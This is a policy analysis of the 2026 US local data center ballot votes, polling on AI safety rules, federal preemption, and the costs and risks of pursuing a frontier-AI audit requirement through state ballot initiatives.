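Some headlines exaggerated the result. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong about North Dakota, where the only measure failed, and most measures elsewhere were not outright bans. Several applied only to data centers above 25 megawatts, which spares ordinary ones but excludes the huge ones that AI companies want. Others imposed 180-day pauses. Projects that already have approval may also be legally protected from the new rules, according to the National Law Review.

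Counts of data-center measures differ slightly. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* reported that Redbud Consulting found at least 45 in November. *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's tally for the whole year as of November 4, in which voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided. More votes on whether to finance or prohibit data centers were due in Arkansas on December 1 and North Dakota on December 15.

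### Who started them, and who paid

Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that citizen petitions produced 31 of the 38 local data center measures certified by September, and local governments referred the other seven. Ohio had 20 of the 38. Nine of the 38 were advisory, so they let voters express an opinion but could not change any law.

A local petition can be very cheap. In Harwood, a town of about 800 people, Michael Swartz needed 40 signatures, and his group collected 91 in three days. He paid for the campaign himself. Construction had already begun, the mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and a councilman warned that the developer might take its site, and the tax revenue, out of the town. Swartz also blamed the measure's defeat on the ballot wording, which the town had written, saying "even I would've voted no."

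The near-perfect record excludes petitions that failed before reaching a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes one in Joplin, Missouri, that was submitted with about 2,800 of the 5,000 required signatures. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the properties. Residents also tend to start petitions where a project has already angered people, so the 41 places don't represent the country as a whole.

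There is little reliable information on spending. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B, a news site. The group has an interest in making the victory look impressive, and Capital B doesn't give the underlying sums. Elon Musk's $474 million went to candidate races, as did the up to $40 million spent on advertisements that mentioned data centers. If the ratio is even roughly right, the companies' spending achieved almost nothing.

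### Power, water and land

Most of these votes were about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that people he met while canvassing nearly always brought up utility bills and data centers. A university poll in Ohio found the same worries about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

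The votes are therefore weak evidence about how voters view AI safety measures. A town that caps data centers at 25 megawatts doesn't change how a company tests its models, and the company can build in the next county. Someone can oppose a data center because of the noise and have no objection to the AI it runs. Someone can also accept data centers but have concerns about AI. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, said in October that it was writing its own AI bill, while its president, Liz Shuler, said that "data centers will be built."

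Some voters probably had both concerns. Capital B cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll can't show how many people were thinking about AI itself.

### Polls on AI safety rules

*AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a poll that asked about AI rules directly. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio between October 19 and 22, 2026. The margin of error was 4.4 points in each state. The pollster's memo doesn't name who paid for the survey.

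| Proposal or statement | Iowa | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands | 94% | 93% |
| Stronger parental controls | 90% | 93% |
| Government safety testing before release | 85% | 87% |
| Chatbots must say they are AI | 81% | 85% |
| Pass reasonable safety measures even if the US isn't always first in the AI race | 67% | 67% |

The poll tested ten proposals, and each got at least 73% support in both states. Republicans preferred safety measures to fewer regulations by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. The Republican sample in each state may have been only about 200 people, which would make the margin of error nearly seven points.

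Support could fall a lot and still be a majority, but the wording helped. Few people will say they oppose "reasonable" measures or want to give dangerous AI to an enemy. The results reported for the ten proposals also don't include a second round of questions after respondents hear opposing arguments, as a campaign's viability poll would. The bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on instructions for self-harm scored lowest, at 73% to 77%. It seems unlikely that people care less about these than about chatbots identifying themselves, so some respondents may dislike the word "ban".

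Polls on data centers have found smaller majorities, but for measures closer to an actual law. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). National polls found more opposition to a nearby data center. In a September Quinnipiac University survey, 72% of voters opposed one.

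### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Ohio may be the first state to vote on data centers. Conserve Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban new ones above 25 megawatts, and the attorney general approved it for signature gathering in March 2026. The group had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures. In June it moved its target to 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions*. If 57% is a fair measure of the amendment's starting support, a six-point drop like that of South Dakota's Medicaid measure would leave it with 51%.

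The Massachusetts proposal is for the 2028 ballot. Before getting a local permit, a data center would need approval from two-thirds of local voters, a contract protecting other customers from its electricity costs, proof of adequate water, and a drought plan. The proposal's sponsor would have to collect 74,574 signatures to advance it.

Neither proposal regulates AI models. No donor seems to have publicly committed money to a statewide AI safety measure for 2027 or 2028. When OpenAI and Common Sense announced their merged ballot measure, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he hoped the act would be "a model for other states", but the two sponsors don't appear to have announced a ballot campaign in any other state.

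## Which features of these programs would carry over to AI safety measures?

AI safety measures would probably start out about as popular as a higher minimum wage, but they would face richer opponents and a federal administration that is trying to stop states from regulating AI. The table rates how likely each feature of the earlier programs is to carry over.

| Feature | Would it carry over? | Main reason |
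|---|---|---|
| Majority support | Likely | Majorities in both parties want more regulation |
| Lawmakers who won't act | Doubtful | Many legislatures already pass AI laws |
| A question voters can grasp | Doubtful | The question can be short, but the law behind it can't |
| A visible beneficiary | Doubtful | Chatbot rules have one, but rules on catastrophic risk don't |
| Text that works in several states | Likely | Drafters can copy existing laws and bills |
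| Repeated wins that add up | Doubtful | One large state's law may change a company's conduct everywhere |
| Trusted local sponsors | Likely | Unions, religious groups and family groups are interested |
| Patient donors | Doubtful | Nobody has publicly committed, and likely donors may own AI shares |
| Small opposition | Unlikely | The companies can afford almost any campaign |
| Federal restraint | Unlikely | The Justice Department is already challenging state AI laws |

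### Popular support and busy legislatures

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If everyone who gave that answer voted for a safety measure, it would get about 60% even in a state where 70% of voters are Republicans and the rest are Democrats. But people who want more regulation may still oppose a particular law. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians split almost evenly on a narrower question, with 46% concerned about relatives using AI for companionship and 43% not concerned.

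AI is not yet closely associated with either party. In the October 2026 poll that Stanciuc reported, Iowa voters split 43% to 43% on which party they trusted on the issue. Medicaid campaigners, by contrast, had to keep Barack Obama's name out of their advertising. AI safety campaigners may lose this advantage, because Democrats won the governorships of Texas and Georgia after running partly on a pause in data center construction, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

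The need for ballot measures is less clear for AI safety than it was for Medicaid expansion, where organizers turned to voters after legislatures had refused for years. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Many bills that year dealt with deepfakes or with telling people they are talking to a chatbot, but California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the safety of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which may make more legislatures willing to act.

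A petition makes more sense where one politician or a small group blocks a popular bill. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an early California bill on frontier models, in 2024. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to try again. Utah allows initiatives, so organizers there could petition if the bill fails again.

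### A short question with a long law behind it

A minimum wage measure essentially sets one number, and the drafters of Medicaid expansion measures could rely on an existing federal program. AI safety has no such program, so a state would have to decide which companies to cover and what to require of them, and then find people able to check compliance.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, illustrates how much a safety law has to define. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A risk would count as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in certain ways, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit.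 Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough. A new federal official would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules.

Voters wouldn't have to read all of this. "Should the largest AI developers undergo an independent safety audit every year?" is no harder to understand than the Medicaid question. But each definition gives opponents something to attack. Klaus and colleagues say Californians look for trusted names among the supporters and opponents, and vote no when in doubt.

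The definitions will also become outdated. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations won't cover those models. A minimum wage measure can adjust for inflation with a formula, but nobody has a formula for updating a computing threshold as development methods improve.

Drafters can let an agency update the rules. Common Sense Media's original California initiative would have required the attorney general to sort children's AI products into four levels of risk, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes another proposal, which would have required companies to submit safety plans to a commission and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission could have limited the expansion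 if it found the plan inadequate.

Giving an agency this much power solves the problem of revision but makes it harder to win over voters, who have to trust officials who haven't been appointed yet. It also makes the law easier for a hostile governor to weaken. Advocates in Maine could ask a judge to order the state to file its Medicaid plan because it clearly hadn't done so, but a court can't easily order an agency to judge AI models well. A governor who disliked the law could appoint commissioners with little expertise and leave them short of staff without openly breaking the law.

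### Beneficiaries and sponsors

Campaigners for children's chatbot rules can feature particular people in their advertisements. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him to commit suicide. A law requiring audits meant to prevent a future cyberattack or engineered disease would protect everybody, so no particular person can say that it would give them something they lack today.

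*extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a tech founder new to AI safety, argues that the field leads with its least motivating message. According to the post, people act on concrete harms close to home, and the data center votes fit that view. But a campaign for an audit of cyberattack risks would mislead voters by showing grieving parents, unless the audit also covered harm to children. For decades, medical marijuana campaigners faced similar accusations of misleading voters. Sponsors of a frontier safety measure could more honestly feature a hospital whose computers hackers had disabled, since the audit would cover AI systems able to help with such attacks.

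Credible supporters look easier to find. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These groups disagree on many issues, so an endorsement from all of them would be informative to voters.

Signing a statement takes much less effort than running a petition, though. Idaho's sheriffs and Missouri's hospitals helped the Medicaid campaigns because they had a practical stake in the result. An AI campaign would need a state's teachers' union or churches to do comparable work, and neither would get new federal funding if the measure passed.

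### What a second win would add

Copying a measure's text from state to state should be fairly simple. Drafters would have to adjust it for each state's single-subject rule and choose an agency to enforce it, but they could reuse the definitions and audit requirements. MultiState thought California's original chatbot initiative could become a template for other states.

Winning in a second state would matter less for AI safety than it did for Medicaid. Expansion in Idaho did not cover anyone in Nebraska, so each state that expanded Medicaid added tens of thousands of people. An AI developer usually offers the same model throughout the country. If one large state requires it to hire an auditor and fix the problems the auditor finds, users elsewhere benefit too, and an identical law in a second state may change only who can sue.

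This depends on the first state being too valuable to leave. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warned in December 2026 that companies might withdraw services from states where compliance was too difficult. He has an interest in saying so, but a developer could plausibly leave a state of a million people for a while, though it couldn't easily leave California.

Further wins would still provide some insurance in case the first state's legislature repealed its law or its attorney general didn't enforce it. Several popular votes could also persuade Congress to adopt the same rule, though seven votes for Medicaid expansion didn't persuade Texas to expand the program. A stricter law in the second state would add more, but its text would differ somewhat from the first state's.

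### The companies' money

Most Medicaid campaigns faced opponents with little money. A frontier safety campaign can't count on that, because technology firms will spend heavily to protect their business model, as the gig companies did with $200 million in 2020. An audit would cost a large developer much less than new employment rules would have cost Uber, so developers would have less commercial reason to spend that much to avoid one. They might do it anyway if they feared that auditors would delay their products or that other states would copy the law.

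AI companies might also disagree with each other. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Only one or two companies might therefore oppose a modest audit requirement, and some might even support it. A commission with the power to stop development would probably unite them against it, much as Montana's tobacco tax provoked Altria.

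The industry has also lost some fights. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. The industry lost nearly all the data center votes too, though those residents were voting against a building near them. Advertisers can more easily raise doubts about an unfamiliar audit rule. They can already cite an estimate by CCIA's economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

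### Federal preemption

State marijuana laws survived despite a federal ban because federal officials mostly left them alone. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to focus on most businesses that followed state marijuana laws. It withdrew that guidance in 2018 but never began a general crackdown. Since 2014 Congress has also barred the department from spending money to block state medical marijuana laws.

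Federal restraint was enough because the marijuana measures mainly removed state penalties. The federal government can't force a state to keep its own criminal laws, so shutting down the market would have taken an enormous number of federal raids and arrests. An AI safety law instead imposes duties on companies, and a single judge can block it at a company's request even if federal officials do nothing.

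Federal officials aren't doing nothing, either. The table gives the main steps up to early December 2026.

| Date | Federal action | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | State laws stayed in force |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 created a task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds | The Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado |
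| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws it considered too burdensome | No statute |
| June 2026 | A House draft proposed a three-year override of state laws on how companies develop AI models | Its authors split it into 11 bills |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal rules override parts of laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |
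| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act proposed to bar new state duties on AI developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Not passed |
| November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand | Full text not released |

None of these steps has overridden a state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force, which has to win in court, with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

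Courts haven't settled much yet about state AI laws. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by making the company alter what its chatbot says, and that the law illegally regulated business outside Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The state replaced the law with a weaker one before any ruling. xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. A judge refused to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and the company appealed.

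An audit law could face both claims that xAI made in Colorado. The speech claim looks weaker, because an audit requirement doesn't control what a chatbot says, although a duty to publish the auditor's report is a kind of compelled speech. The claim about business in other states is more awkward for supporters, since they would want the law to change companies' conduct everywhere.

Congress could do far more damage to these measures than the task force could. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new third-party audit duties on frontier developers, which is what an audit initiative would do. A state constitutional amendment wouldn't help, because federal law overrides state constitutions too.

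Trahan's newer version would preempt only weaker state laws, so a stricter audit initiative could survive. But her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

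Losing state audits wouldn't necessarily be bad if a good federal audit replaced them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its broad override of state laws made it harmful on balance. State initiatives could give safety advocates leverage in negotiations over a federal framework.

Children's measures are much safer from federal preemption. The executive order suggests leaving child safety to the states, and both versions of the FRONTIER Act appear to preserve laws protecting minors. Children's measures are also the easiest AI measures to explain to voters, while a frontier audit is harder to explain and more exposed to preemption.

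### Donors who own AI shares

Statewide AI safety measures still have no donor as patient as Soros, Lewis or the Fairness Project. Common Sense Media began its California campaign with $1 million from people it called "concerned citizens". After the merger, OpenAI was to add at least $10 million, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

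Voters can easily see the conflict of interest when a company pays for a law that regulates it, but an individual shareholder's interest is harder to spot. Some of the people most worried about AI are also early investors in it. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI and signed the declaration on human control. His investment doesn't make his concern insincere, and strict rules might well cost him money.

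Still, a shareholder could gain from a safety law, much as marijuana companies gained from some cannabis measures. Moving a revenue threshold can exempt one developer and cover its rival. An audit rule would cost a newcomer more than it would cost a company that already pays for outside testing. A weak law that voters have approved can also make a stronger one harder to pass. Owners of auditing firms would profit more directly, because every covered developer would have to hire an auditor.

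Disclosure would help with some of this. State campaign reports typically list an individual donor's name and employer but not their investments, and donors who give through a 501(c)(4) may not be named at all. A ballot program could publish its large donors' holdings in AI and auditing companies before it starts collecting signatures, so that journalists and opponents would know which clauses to examine. But voters can only accept or reject the whole text, so they couldn't remove a clause even if they learned that it benefits a donor.

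The program could also hire drafters who own no AI shares, publish their drafts for comment and explain every later change. These steps should keep out favors as crude as Ohio's marijuana monopoly. Donors could still refuse to pay for a draft they dislike, as Washington's marijuana donors did over home growing. They could pledge the money before seeing a draft, though few probably would.

Neither remedy addresses how a measure's subject is chosen. A donor with AI shares may sincerely prefer an audit requirement to a law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause. If all the likely donors share that preference, voters may never get to consider the liability law, even if independent drafters write the audit measure carefully.

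### Published arguments about the ballot route

The simplest argument for initiatives is that voters want more regulation than politicians will sign. In 2025 MultiState, which tracks state legislation, called going to the voters "probably a smart bet" for supporters of the vetoed chatbot bill. It cited a survey in which 72% to 79% of respondents said AI companies should be liable for various kinds of advice from their chatbots.

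The Fulcrum's *Put AI on the Ballot* argues on more democratic grounds for a national vote that wouldn't bind Congress. It says that AI affects too much of daily life to leave to "a handful of tech billionaires and career politicians", and that the results would show voters whether their representatives listen. The country has no process for such a vote, but the argument also applies to advisory questions in states and cities. The LessWrong post adds that money wins political fights when the public isn't paying much attention, but votes win when it is. This is a reasonable hope, although most of the expensive losses described earlier drew a lot of public attention.

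MultiState also gives two of the better arguments against using initiatives for AI policy. Legislators can amend a bill after hearing from the people it affects, whereas an initiative's text is fixed once the state clears it for signature gathering. The text will also be old by the time it takes effect. For example, language that Common Sense wrote in 2025 wouldn't have become law until 2027.

Legislatures can be just as slow on a controversial subject, so the delay is a weak argument for using them instead. California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Newsom signed its successor 19 months later. The more serious problem is that voters could approve a measure with a known mistake because nobody could correct the text before the vote. Fiefia criticised the proposed federal override by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and his point also counts against any initiative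 that legislators can't easily update.

Klaus and colleagues are mostly cautious. They note that only 19% of the 2,152 initiatives submitted in California have reached the ballot. Of those, 35% passed, so about one proposal in 15 became law. A well-funded campaign should do much better, because many of the failed proposals had no money for a petition. They also note that voters have rarely, if ever, used direct democracy to govern a general-purpose technology such as electricity or the personal computer, so there is little experience to learn from.

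### An audit requirement in three states

Suppose a program's organizers want to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings. They are considering a small state, a middle-sized state and a large one that no major developer could realistically leave. All three allow initiated statutes, which pass with a simple majority.

The budgets below come from earlier campaigns in states of roughly those sizes. Each total includes the cost of the petition, which the table also shows separately at $15 per required signature.

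| State | Petition | Low total budget | High total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.8 million (Idaho's 2018 requirement) | $1.8 million (Idaho, Medicaid, 2018) | $9.8 million (Montana, Medicaid, 2018) |
| Middle-sized | $3.7 million (Ohio's requirement for both rounds) | $6.7 million (Ohio, marijuana, 2023) | $40 million (Michigan, abortion rights, 2022) |
| Large | $8.2 million (California's requirement) | $25.1 million (California, marijuana, 2016) | $80 million (California, Proposition 3, 2026) |
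| All three | About $13 million | About $34 million | About $130 million |

The campaigns in the low column faced at most $2.1 million in opposition, so those budgets are realistic only if most AI companies stay out. A budget in the high column doesn't guarantee a win, since Montana's campaign lost. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

The program could stop at several points before spending most of this money:

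1. It first checks federal law. If Congress has barred new state audit duties, it stops in all three states. If Congress has barred only weaker laws, it continues with a text stricter than the federal one.
2. Drafters without AI investments write the text. They could require the FRONTIER Act's simpler audit, which checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety plan. A company with a poor plan could pass that audit, but judging whether the plan is good enough takes more expertise and gives opponents more to attack. The text should also fund the state office that will enforce it. The program stops if outside lawyers find a constitutional problem that redrafting can't fix.
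3. Pollsters run a viability poll that includes the companies' best arguments. Since support for California's billionaire tax fell by about eight points, 60% at the start would be a sensible minimum. Between 55% and 60%, the drafters could simplify the text and poll again. Below 55%, the program should drop that state.
4. At least two respected organisations from outside the AI field agree to lead the campaign in each state and contribute some of their own money. If only national AI groups are willing, the program doesn't go ahead there.
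5. The sponsors offer the text to legislators. If they pass a similar law with real penalties, the program has succeeded and can stop. In California, the sponsors can keep negotiating during the petition.
6. The program pays for signatures only after donors have pledged the low budget and agreed on how much more they would give if the companies fight. It polls again before the deadline for withdrawing the measure. If support has already fallen below half, withdrawing saves most of the campaign budget and avoids a public defeat.

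Government safety testing had enough support in the Iowa and Ohio poll that a private audit could poll 25 points lower and still meet the minimum in the third step, at least before voters hear the companies' arguments.

An AI program that started small, as the Medicaid organizers did in Maine, might hold its first three votes in 2028, 2030 and 2032, and by the third vote the first text could be badly out of date. It would probably do better to start with the large state, where a win could change developers' conduct nationwide. A trial in the small state would be worth the delay mainly if lawyers doubted that the text would survive in court. Adding the small and middle-sized states would cost another $8.5 million to $50 million, and if the large state's law worked, most of that money would only provide a backup.
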